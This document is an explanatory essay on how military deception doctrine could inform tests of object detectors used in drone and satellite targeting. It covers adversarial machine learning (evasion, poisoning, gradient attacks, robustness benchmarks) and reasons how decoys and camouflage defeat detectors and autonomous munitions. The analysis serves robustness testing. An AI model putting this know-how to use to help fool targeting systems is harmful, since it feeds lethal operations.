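# Military deception doctrine as a source of tests for machine perception

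## How machines find objects, and how they can be attacked

Military deception means deliberately misleading an enemy about where one's forces are, what they consist of and what they will do next. Armies use camouflage, decoys, feints and ruses, and for most of history they had to mislead a person, such as a scout, a pilot or an analyst of photographs. Some of the observers are now machine-learning systems, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, which find and name objects in drone and satellite images. Computer scientists study how to make such programs fail in a field called adversarial machine learning. They and military officers work on a similar problem, but they approach it differently and use different terms.

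### From an image to a labelled box

A detector is a model that locates objects in an image and assigns each one to a class, such as "truck", "tank" or "person". Its input is a grid of numbers giving the brightness and colour of every pixel. A neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable constants, turns this grid into increasingly abstract patterns. The early stages detect edges and textures, and the later ones detect something like a wheel or a gun barrel. For many candidate positions, the network then computes a score for each class on its list and four numbers that define a box. Several candidates usually land on the same object, so many detectors keep the box with the highest score and discard the ones that overlap it heavily. The output is a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

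That score is not strictly a probability. A detector can give a score of 0.9 to each of a hundred boxes and be wrong about far more than ten of them, particularly on unfamiliar images. Somebody also has to choose a threshold, the score below which the system discards a box. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives, which are reports of objects that are absent or mislabeled, but increase false negatives, which are real objects that the system misses.

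Suppose four trucks stand in a field and the detector returns five boxes. From highest score to lowest, the boxes lie on a truck (0.95), a second truck (0.90), a shed (0.70), a third truck (0.60) and a boulder (0.30). The fourth truck, parked under trees, gets no box.

| Threshold | Boxes reported | Trucks found | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
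| 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Engineers describe these outcomes with two ratios. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. At a threshold of 0.8, precision is 100 per cent and recall is 50 per cent; at 0.5, both are 75 per cent. The better threshold depends on the job. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on testing AI for the US Air Force, suggests that a system for fixing and targeting may need high precision even if that lowers recall, while a surveillance mission may need the reverse.

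Because the threshold is a matter of choice, researchers usually compare detectors with a score that covers all thresholds at once: mean average precision, or mAP. A box first has to overlap the true outline of the object by some minimum, often half of the area that the two rectangles cover together. Then one goes down the list of boxes from the most confident to the least and notes the precision each time a real truck turns up. In the field above this gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and zero for the truck that the detector never found. The average is 0.69, or 69 on a scale of 100. If the same detector scores 81 on cars, its mAP over the two classes is 75. (Published benchmarks smooth the calculation a little and often average over stricter overlaps as well.)

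A mAP of 75 does not mean that the detector finds three objects in four. The boulder in the example does not lower the score, because it ranks below the last real truck on the list, and fifty more boulders with a confidence of 0.30 would not lower it either. An operator with a threshold of 0.2 would have to look at all fifty. A fall in mAP by itself also does not show whether the detector missed tanks or reported tanks that were not there, and that difference matters to an enemy trying to hide a battalion.

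### Training data and distribution shift

Training sets the adjustable constants. People collect images, draw boxes around the objects and label them, and a training program changes the constants little by little until the network's boxes match the human ones. The detector learns what a truck is only from these labeled images. If nearly every truck in the collection stands on a road in summer, then asphalt and summer light may come to raise the "truck" score along with wheels and a cab.

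Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies give the example of a model trained without images from freezing weather, which will be inaccurate in the cold. Many shifts are slower and harder to notice, such as changes in the landscape, dirt building up on a lens, or a sensor software update that slightly alters the picture. Models also lack a robust way to flag inputs unlike anything in their training data. A detector processes an unfamiliar image the same way as a familiar one, and its output has the same form, either a box with a confidence score or no box.

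War produces such shifts quickly, and some are deliberate. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the distance at which drones in Ukraine recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. It adds that the models need a constant supply of fresh battlefield data because the enemy keeps refining its evasion. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) mentions Russian trucks with zebra stripes, which few training sets contain. Unlike the weather, an opponent can look for the variation that harms detection most and use it every time, so an average over natural conditions may overstate how well a system will do in a war.

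### Attackers, what they know and what they can change

Testing a detector against an opponent requires a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can afford. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It does not classify them by cost, which an army with a thousand trucks to hide would consider early in its planning.

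In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants or alters training examples so that the model learns something false. Evasion means changing the inputs to a model that is already in service. Most camouflage and decoys are forms of evasion. The National Academies note that they could also serve as poisoning, since a side that expects the enemy to collect pictures of its vehicles for training can influence what those pictures show.

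Attacks range from white-box to black-box, depending on how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its architecture and training data. NIST concedes that this is a very strong assumption but defends it as a way to test against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the internals and typically works by submitting inputs and observing the outputs. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use interfaces open to ordinary users. This is true of a commercial cloud service, but a detector on an enemy drone offers no such interface, and people on the ground learn only whether the drone targeted them.

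Attackers without access to a model can train a substitute, compute an attack against it and hope that the attack also works on the real one. This happens often enough that researchers have a name for it, transferability. How much it matters in war is still disputed. In one report, the National Academies formally found that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with ordinary protections, but warned a few pages later in the same chapter that such attacks may still succeed by transfer from a more accessible model.

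It also matters whether the attacker can change the image file or the scene itself. A digital attack alters the file, for instance by changing every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. This requires access to the data, and someone who has broken into a military network may have simpler ways to do harm. A physical attack changes the scene in front of the sensor. NIST describes printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition and black and white stickers that made a vision model misread road signs. Physical attacks have to work despite changes in distance, angle and light, and despite the limits of the camera. Detectors are also harder to evade than classifiers, which give a whole image one label, because the attack has to work on many candidate boxes of different sizes at once.

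Some evidence shows how real attackers try to fool machines, though it comes from crime, not war. NIST recounts a study of a commercial system for detecting fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 pages that the system had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that someone had altered to evade it by cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of computed patterns. The sample would not include attacks that made the system misclassify a page with high confidence. Still, many of the more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity-checking service ID.me in the second half of 2020 used similarly simple methods, including masks and photographs of other people, and a later suspect wore wigs.

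Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as its adversary. The National Academies want the Air Force to fund it for two situations. In one, the adversary breaks into the computers and uses whatever attacks the access allows. In the other, it doesn't break in, and uses camouflage, concealment and denial, methods already familiar to officers in 1944, to spoil the model's training or to evade the model in use.

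### Detectors in military use in 2026

The US military's best-known use of detectors is sorting surveillance imagery. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how computer-vision models in the current platform find possible targets in live satellite or drone video, and a yellow box appears around each on the user's screen. Analysts review and validate the labels. A user can then compare available weapons and order the strike in the same interface. The United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026. That figure doesn't show how much checking each target received, and planners may have chosen some of the targets long before.

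Human review does not correct every error, and some errors lie outside the detector's task. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reconstructs a 2019 strike in Syria during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of harm. The label "vehicle" was correct but gave no information about who was inside.

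Detectors also steer drones through the last part of their flight, a task called terminal guidance, because jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone. A Ukrainian pilot told Reuters in November 2025 that hitting a target 20 kilometres away, apparently a Russian tank, had been possible only with an AI-assisted targeting system. According to the newsletter Trench Art, large-scale use of such guidance began in 2025 for small short-range drones and in 2026 for mid-range fixed-wing drones. The Hornet, one of the longer-range types, uses an AI-enabled optical system to detect and track targets. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reported in September that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets at targets inside Russia in three months.

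In most of these strikes a person still picks the target, or at least the place. An exception may have come on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts consider these the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. But according to The Insider, operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, and the software selected its own target only once it was there. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching them. Ukrainian specialists examined the wreckage, which is one way a side can learn something about a model it cannot query.

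American policy classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself once someone has activated it. A supervised autonomous weapon also acts by itself, but an operator watches and can intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case that is hard to classify. In its example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, a detector does much of the selecting. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but there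 is no agreed definition of that phrase. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), President Trump ordered in June 2026 that the directive be updated within 90 days and that unnecessary barriers to the rapid deployment of AI be removed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told the Senate that humans make the lethal decisions, CNN reports. It adds that the law sets no explicit limit on where in the process a military may use AI.

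Whatever the human's role, much depends on whether the detection box is right. The 2023 version of the directive calls for evaluation in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action", which leaves testers to work out which actions to try. Research helps them less than its volume suggests. The National Academies found that work on adversarial attacks concentrates on benchmark datasets, which are standard collections of test images, and judged these inadequate for simulating operational attacks. Reports from the field are also hard to interpret. CSIS credits recognition software in Ukraine with countering decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, but a decoy meant to fool a pilot may be easier for software to detect than one meant to fool the software. This leaves open which tests can show how such a system will fare against an opponent who wants it to fail.

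## What military doctrine means by deception

An army usually hides a tank from a drone to achieve some further goal, such as keeping an enemy commander's reserves in the wrong place. The US armed forces explain in public manuals how officers should plan for such results. The two main ones are the Army's field manual *Army Support to Military Deception* (FM 3-13.4, 2019) and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, which covers all the services and takes precedence if the two conflict.

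Both still appear to be in force in 2026. The current joint publication replaced an edition of January 2012, and the Joint Staff's *Joint Doctrine Update* (2017) listed the revision as due for signature within six months. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Deception* (2024) still refers readers to it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Army Intelligence and Security Doctrine*, a list last updated in July 2024, marks many publications as superseded but not the Army's manual. *Train to Lie* (2026), an article by an Army officer in Small Wars Journal, also treats that manual as current. The joint publication has a classified appendix that covers deception in cyberspace, among other things, so the public text is an incomplete guide to how the US military would treat an enemy's software.

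### From the commander's goal to what the enemy sees

Under the American definition, military deception must lead enemy decision makers to act, or fail to act, in a way that helps one's own mission, so a false belief alone does not count as success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff summarise the process as "see, think, do", in which the enemy commander sees an event, draws a conclusion and acts on it. Planners work backwards from the action they want. An example from the U.S. Marine Corps introduces most of the vocabulary.

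A commander wants to attack along a route called Line Bravo with a decisive advantage in strength. This is the deception goal, what the commander's own side wants to achieve. The deception objective is what the enemy must do, in this case keep its reserve in place from the third to the sixth day of the operation. The deception target is the decision maker with the authority to bring that about, Colonel Doe, the enemy officer who controls the reserve. To act as planned, Doe must believe that he faces no immediate threat, and this belief is called the desired perception. He will only believe it if he sees no forces ready to attack near his defensive line, so the planners' last step is to camouflage the tanks waiting there.

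Under this plan, the camouflage works only if the colonel leaves his reserve alone. The deception could fail even if a drone missed every tank, because a prisoner might talk. It could also succeed after the drone spotted several tanks, if nobody passed on the report.

Colonel Doe learns about the tanks indirectly, through conduits, which are information paths such as a reconnaissance unit, an intelligence service or the news. A typical conduit consists of a sensor, a means of transmission and one or more nodes on the way to the target. A filter is a node that combines, summarises or biases the information passing through it. The Joint Chiefs call a conduit simple if it has no filter, and complex if it has filters that may change the content, add context or alter the time of delivery.

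An indicator is a detectable sign of what a force is or intends, such as tracks in mud. It becomes an observable only when a conduit picks it up, so tracks that no drone or other conduit picks up cannot deceive anyone. Supporting observables make the false picture more credible, while competing observables contradict it, as when fuel trucks keep driving up to an apparently empty wood. Planners can hide the trucks, disable the conduit that would report them, work them into the deception or accept the risk.

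The deception story ties the observables together. Planners write it from the enemy's point of view, as the estimate they want the enemy's intelligence staff to produce. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Deception* (2012, since superseded) sets four tests for the story: the target must find it believable, be able to verify it through several sources, find it consistent with what he knows of the deceiver's habits, and think the deceiver capable of carrying it out. Most of what the target sees should also be true, because each added falsehood is another that a competing observable can expose.

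The officer in Small Wars Journal describes an exercise in Alaska that had all these parts on a small scale. Soldiers left radios transmitting in empty areas, next to heated tents and false snowmobile trails. The opposing side picked up the signals with electronic sensors and sent a reconnaissance drone to look. The drone's operator saw heat and trails and took them as confirmation. Attack drones occasionally followed and destroyed an empty tent kilometres from the real positions. The radios attracted attention, while the tents and trails served as supporting observables for a different sensor. The officer gives no figures for how often the trick failed.

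Commanders use two kinds of measure to judge whether a deception is working. Measures of performance cover the "see" stage, meaning whether the unit staged the event and whether the enemy registered it and passed it on. Measures of effectiveness cover what the target concluded and did. A detector's mAP is relevant to the "see" stage, but a test limited to that stage leaves out the conclusions and actions by which officers judge success.

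### Two kinds of ambiguity and five tactics

Ambiguity-increasing deception presents an enemy commander with several plausible plans at once, so that he delays, spreads his forces out or does nothing. The U.S. Army recommends it against indecisive opponents who avoid risk. Ambiguity-decreasing deception makes the commander certain of a wrong conclusion. It suits strong-minded opponents but is harder to plan, since the deceiver needs detailed knowledge of the enemy's beliefs and of how his intelligence system works.

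The Army lists five tactics for producing these effects. A diversion draws the enemy's attention and forces away from the main operation. A feint is an attack that makes contact with the enemy to mislead them about where or when the main attack will come. A demonstration is a show of force without contact. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, American commanders placed a Marine landing force in the Persian Gulf to draw Iraqi troops to the coast while the main attack came from the west (*After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine*, 2024). A ruse deliberately lets enemy intelligence obtain false information, such as a forged order. A display is a static portrayal of forces or equipment, such as a row of inflatable tanks.

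These categories overlap, since the Army's definition of a diversion includes feints. Joint doctrine lists only four, omitting diversion, and calls them techniques, a word the Army uses only for smaller methods such as amplifying a unit's signature. The law of armed conflict permits ruses but forbids perfidy, which means winning an enemy's trust in a legal protection in order to betray that trust. Examples of perfidy include feigning surrender to set a trap and carrying armed combatants in an ambulance marked with a red cross. Testers can leave out such tricks only if they expect the opponent to obey the law.

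Barton Whaley, an American scholar who collected historical cases of deception, proposed a different division in 1982. He argued that every deception hides something real and shows something false, and that there are three ways of doing each.

| Purpose | Form | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the real | Masking | The object blends into its background | A net and branches over a tank |
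| Hiding the real | Repackaging | The object looks like something else | A canvas frame that makes a tank look like a truck |
| Hiding the real | Dazzling | The object stays visible but is hard to make out | Bold stripes that obscure a warship's heading |
| Showing the false | Mimicking | One thing imitates another | A lone truck that transmits the radio traffic of a headquarters |
| Showing the false | Inventing | Something new and false appears | An inflatable tank in an empty field |
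| Showing the false | Decoying | Attention goes to a false alternative | Noisy preparations where no attack will come |

Soldiers use the word "decoy" for an object such as an inflatable tank, whereas Whaley's "decoying" means steering attention. His forms of deception also affect a detector in different ways. Masking should cause false negatives, and inventing should cause false positives. Repackaging should cause a wrong label, so that the detector misses a tank and reports a truck. Decoying may work without any detector error. If real tanks make the noisy preparations to draw attention, a detector that reports each tank correctly helps the deceiver.

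### Maxims and maskirovka

Planners also pass down maxims, and two come up often. Magruder's principle is that it is easier to maintain an enemy commander's existing belief than to change it. John Magruder, a Confederate general in the American Civil War, had to slow George McClellan's larger army on its way to Richmond. McClellan already believed he was outnumbered, and Magruder encouraged that belief.

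Jones's dilemma is named after R. V. Jones, a British physicist who worked in scientific intelligence during the Second World War. Deception becomes harder with each additional conduit through which the enemy can check the real situation. But the enemy is more likely to believe the deception when the deceiver manipulates more of those conduits. The deceiver therefore has a reason not to jam or shoot down every enemy sensor. For example, a planner may leave a drone alone so that it films inflatable decoy tanks.

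The U.S. Army traces its maxims to game theory, social science, decision analysis and history, but it gives only one or two examples for some and none for others, including Jones's dilemma. The maxims are closer to professional advice than to tested findings.

Soviet and later Russian officers have used one word, maskirovka (from the Russian verb for masking), for a wider range of activity. It covers concealment, imitation with dummies, demonstrative manoeuvres and disinformation, at every level from a single trench to national strategy. Before its offensive in Belorussia in June 1944, the Red Army hid its build-up there and encouraged German commanders to keep expecting the main attack further south. Soviet theorists also developed the idea of reflexive control, which means feeding an opponent information so that his own reasoning leads him to choose what the deceiver wants. This is close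 to the American idea of a deception target.

The two traditions differ most over everyday concealment. American doctrine classes camouflage as operations security, the protection of information about one's own plans, which can support a deception. A net used only to keep a gun crew alive is maskirovka, but it has no deception target or objective in the American sense. The officer in Small Wars Journal complains that the Army's manual covers brigades and larger formations but has no terms for the tricks a squad uses to protect itself. That is slightly overstated, since the manual assigns tactical deception to "division, and below" and mentions lower-echelon combatants as possible targets. Still, much of what soldiers now do to survive under drones fits the Russian term more easily. The American scheme is more useful to a tester in another way, because it requires the planner to name the enemy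 action that would count as success.

### Operation Fortitude, 1944

The best-known deception of the Second World War protected the Allied landings in Normandy. The overall plan, Operation Bodyguard, used both kinds of ambiguity. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, it increased the number of possibilities by threatening parallel invasions through Norway and the Balkans, while convincing the Germans that any invasion of France would come at the Pas-de-Calais, the stretch of French coast closest to England. Fortitude was the part of Bodyguard that dealt with Norway and the Pas-de-Calais.

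The deception goal was to get the Allied armies safely ashore in Normandy and keep them there. The objective in France was to keep the German Fifteenth Army around the Pas-de-Calais for at least two weeks after the landing. The deception target was Adolf Hitler, who controlled much of the armoured reserve, along with his senior commanders. The desired perception was that the main invasion would come at the Pas-de-Calais. The U.S. Army uses the case to illustrate Magruder's principle, because the Allies had learned from reconnaissance and intercepted messages that Hitler and his advisers already thought the invasion would probably come there. But Hitler's expectations wavered more than this suggests, and in the spring of 1944 he also spoke of Normandy.

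In the deception story, a large army group under the American general George Patton was gathering in south-east England to cross the Channel at its narrowest point. The Allies moored dummy landing craft in eastern harbours and broadcast radio traffic for divisions that did not exist. They also provided a real supporting observable by bombing the area around Calais more heavily than Normandy.

German intelligence had three main conduits: reconnaissance aircraft, radio interception and agents in Britain. The British controlled all the known agents and waited to use them for deception until the invasion justified the risk of exposing them. The most trusted agent, a Spaniard named Juan Pujol whom the British codenamed Garbo, reported to a German intelligence station in Madrid, which passed his messages to Berlin. There the army's intelligence branch for the west acted as a filter, combining the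 agents' reports with other evidence. It credited the Allies with far more divisions in Britain than they had, and this bias helped the deception.

The dummies probably mattered less than their fame suggests, because German aircraft rarely got through to photograph them. Roger Hesketh, an officer who helped run Fortitude and later wrote its internal history, concluded that the double agents had contributed most to the deception. In the manuals' terms, many of the dummy landing craft remained indicators because no conduit picked them up.

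The invasion itself was the largest competing observable. The planners had prepared the story to account for it by presenting Normandy as a preliminary attack, meant to draw German reserves away from Calais before Patton crossed. Pujol sent this argument to Madrid on 9 June, three days after the landing, and the German high command then halted an armoured division on its way to Normandy. Historians disagree about how much his message influenced that decision. Most of the Fifteenth Army stayed where it was for weeks.

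The Allies followed the results through Ultra, the intelligence they gained by decoding German messages. The Army's manual cites the German troops who remained in Norway as feedback that the deception had succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hitler had kept a large garrison in Norway for years and might have left it there anyway.

### Is a detector a conduit, a filter or a target?

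In 1944, people interpreted the evidence at every stage between the dummy landing craft and Hitler. A detector now does part of that work, and it is not obvious which of the doctrine's terms applies to it. Both manuals say that the enemy's surveillance system is "normally not the target" and that planners should treat it as the primary conduit to the decision-maker.

The word "normally" allows for exceptions, and other passages come close to making some. Deception in support of operations security aims to confuse foreign intelligence services in general, so its planners don't target a particular commander or seek a specific action. The U.S. Army defines a decoy as an imitation meant to deceive "enemy surveillance devices" or mislead enemy evaluation, and its definition of electromagnetic deception includes misleading weapons that depend on electromagnetic energy. The U.S. Marine Corps writes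 about exploiting enemy systems that are both "human and machine". Still, none of these passages calls a machine a deception target. The definition requires a decision maker with authority, and the Marine Corps adds that the deceiver must affect the target's mental state.

Chinese officers seem more willing to treat an AI model as something to deceive in its own right. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that the People's Liberation Army is teaching its troops "to fight the model as much as the soldier". The troops learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them. This does not show that Chinese planners have stopped trying to deceive the commander behind the model.

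The three possible answers give different results in different systems. Suppose a drone films a valley, a detector draws boxes around objects, and software adds every box that scores above a threshold to an alert queue. An analyst reviews the queue and forwards the convincing alerts to a commander, who can order a strike. The whole path from the camera to the commander is a conduit, so the term is correct but too broad to describe the detector. A planner who assumed that the detector passes everything through would wrongly expect the analyst to see whatever the camera recorded.

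"Filter" fits the detector much better. The Army's definition of a node includes physical things as well as people, so a machine qualifies. The detector reduces hours of video to a list, discards whatever scores below the threshold and carries a bias from its training data. A deceiver hiding a battalion needs false negatives, while one displaying a battalion that does not exist needs the detector to report inflatable tanks as tanks with high confidence, because otherwise it discards them before they can mislead the commander.

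The detector has no authority to order a strike, so it is not the target of the deception in this system. However, its omissions come close to being decisions. An analyst can reject a false alert, but a missed tank never appears in the queue, so nobody makes a decision about it. The software's result is final unless somebody also watches the raw video or another sensor finds the tank.

When a munition searches an area by itself and attacks the object with the highest score for "tank", the deception target is in practice the software. No person reviews the detector's output before the attack, so the detector cannot be a conduit or filter for a human decision-maker. If the deception objective is for the munition to hit an inflatable tank, the decision that achieves it comes from the model and the rule for choosing the highest score.

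For questions of responsibility, authority belongs to the commander who launched the weapon. But he has seen neither the tank nor the decoy, so he cannot mistake one for the other. He may still have been deceived earlier. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, for example, false intelligence could have misled the operators who chose the petrol station, and a decoy there could have misled the software that chose what to hit. A defender would have to plan these two deceptions separately.

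Much of the advice in the manuals assumes that the target has a mind, and only some of it carries over to a model. Magruder's principle has a rough counterpart in training data. A detector tends to give high scores to whatever resembles its labelled examples, so a decoy should look like the tanks in those examples. A planner can study a general's past battles but usually cannot see an enemy's training set.

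Ambiguity also works differently against a munition. Ten equally convincing tanks might stop a cautious commander from acting, but the munition attacks whichever scores highest, however small the margin, unless its designers programmed it to break off. If nine of the ten are decoys and chance decides which scores highest, the decoys save the real tank nine times out of ten without delaying the attack.

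A detector of this kind also lacks suspicion. It scores a tank from its appearance and surroundings and has no step for assessing why someone put it there, whereas a human analyst might wonder why an enemy had parked it in the middle of an open field. The Belgian authorities showed such suspicion early in the Second World War, when a German aircraft made a forced landing in Belgium carrying genuine plans for the invasion of Belgium and Holland. They took the plans for a deception because they had obtained them so easily.

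Deceiving a munition also allows less time than deceiving a commander. Planners of a conventional deception estimate how long an observable will take to pass through the enemy's filters and reach the commander. This may take days, and they can adjust the story if it is failing. A munition may go from image to attack within seconds, so the deceiver has to prepare everything in advance and learns the result from where the munition explodes.

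A detector's role can change during a flight. While the radio link works, the detector draws boxes on the drone pilot's screen, which filter what the pilot notices. If jamming cuts the link and the drone then selects a target by itself, the detector becomes the deception target. A threat model for such a drone has to state who or what decides at each stage, because an inflatable tank must convince the pilot before the link fails, but afterwards it only needs to get a higher score from the detector than its surroundings do.

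## What benchmark perturbations assume about the attacker

A military deception planner chooses the decision the enemy should make, then works out what the enemy needs to see to make it. Most research on adversarial machine learning instead takes a single image and limits how far an attacker may alter it. This limit makes attacks and defences easy to compare, but it relies on assumptions about the attacker that don't describe an army well.

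### The norm-bounded attack

Take an image that a model handles correctly. The attacker looks for the small change that does the most damage:

maximise L(x + d, y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ e

Here x is the original image, written as a list of brightness values, and y is its correct label. The change d is a list with one number to add to each value. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change, and e is the budget, the largest size allowed. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found essentially this setup in well over fifty papers on defences.

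Two norms are common. The max norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of e lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than e. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Limiting it lets the attacker change many pixels slightly or a few pixels more heavily.

The most common budget for the max norm is 8/255. Digital images usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale this range to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 means eight steps, or about 3 per cent of the range, so a grey pixel with brightness 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. In a colour image, the red, green and blue values of each pixel can all move by this much. Even a 32 by 32 pixel image has 3,072 such values, and the effects add up if each shift pushes the model slightly towards the wrong answer.

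An attacker who knows the model's internals can compute the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each input value increases the loss. Projected gradient descent, a standard method, changes the input slightly in the direction that increases the loss, trims any change that exceeds the budget and repeats this, often twenty times or more. The same procedure can make a detector drop a correct bounding box, shift it or produce a false one.

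People often describe such changes as imperceptible, which is roughly but not strictly true. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares changes of 8/255 with ordinary image editing. By one measure of visual similarity, they were about as large as cropping two pixels and resizing the picture, and close inspection revealed them in a minority of images. The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is large in any of these norms, because a pixel along the edge of a white roof, for example, may go from nearly 255 to nearly 0.

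### What the budget is for and what a score proves

Testers need to know the right answer for every altered image. If the budget is small enough, they can keep the original label without rechecking the image. With a large budget, the attacker could paint out the tank, and a detector that reported no tank would be right. The budget also gives every research group the same task. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who proposed this kind of test in 2014 meant it as an easily evaluated toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder ones. Ian Goodfellow, one of those 2014 researchers, also co-wrote the 2018 critique.

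Benchmarks usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after the attack. If a model gets 90 of 100 images right before the attack and 60 after it, its robust accuracy is 60 per cent. This figure is an upper limit, because a better attack might find harmful changes that the first one missed. For this reason, defences have often looked stronger than they were. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 that later work showed to be weaker than reported. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), describes another study that defeated 13. Researchers now often use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to avoid overestimating a defence by testing it with a weak attack of their own.

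The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the training program keeps generating attacked images and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. NIST warns that this takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

Certified robustness is stronger evidence because it proves that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer for a particular image. One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. A large majority shows that the image is well away from the point where the answer would change. If 99 per cent of noisy copies agree and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, no change with a Euclidean norm below about 0.58 can alter the answer. This guarantee holds with a high stated probability, because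 the majority is estimated from a sample. The other method, formal verification, analyses the network's arithmetic directly but becomes too slow for large networks.

A certificate covers only the images for which the proof succeeds, and only the chosen norm and budget. It proves that the model's answer is stable, so a model that wrongly calls a tank a truck can still have a certificate for that answer. A camouflage net changes thousands of pixels by far more than eight steps, so no guarantee of this kind covers it.

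### Common corruptions

A second family of benchmarks uses damage that cameras and weather might cause. The best known is ImageNet-C, which *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes as applying 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and snow, at five levels of severity to a standard collection of photographs. COCO-C does the same for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that researchers use to test detectors. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) also lists versions for infrared images.

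Corruption benchmarks test every model on the same changes, such as fog, without computing them against any particular model. They therefore test distribution shift, with no opponent choosing the conditions. The changes can be much larger than 8/255, but the label then becomes less certain. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity level because the damage often hides the object.

*REOBench* (2025) indicates the size of the effect for images taken from above. One detector scored 62.3 mAP on clean images and an average of 56.8 over twelve kinds of change. Haze lowered the score only to 59.3, but rescaling the image lowered it to 51.6. The scale of a drone's footage also changes as it climbs or descends, so a test at one altitude may overstate a detector's accuracy.

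### Where the scores stand in 2026

RobustBench, the main public ranking for norm-bounded attacks, covers models that classify whole images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of RobustBench's defended models with undefended ones. The table shows the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

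| Images and budget | Robust accuracy (%) | Same model, unaltered images (%) | Best undefended model, unaltered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 75.3 | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 87.3 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 44.8 | 75.1 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 91.0 |

Even the best defended model gets about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 pictures wrong under attack, and all four make more errors on ordinary images than undefended models do. Part of that gap comes from comparing different designs. When Bunzel matched each defended model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the average loss of accuracy on ordinary images was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so newer defences may do better.

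Results also depend on the norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that testing RobustBench models under several norms revealed failures that a score for one norm did not show.

Detectors have received less attention. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers 61 of them under norm-bounded attacks and 23 to 25 kinds of corruption. Detectors that scored well on ordinary images also tended to do better on corrupted ones, but resistance to corruption did not correlate with resistance to attack. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the comparison used each detector's worst result, and almost all failed completely under a few corruptions, such as simulated motion blur. The attacks were also general-purpose, and attacks designed for detectors might have ranked the detectors differently. Still, a buyer cannot assume that a detector that scores well on one of these tests will do well on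 the other.

### The benchmark as a threat model

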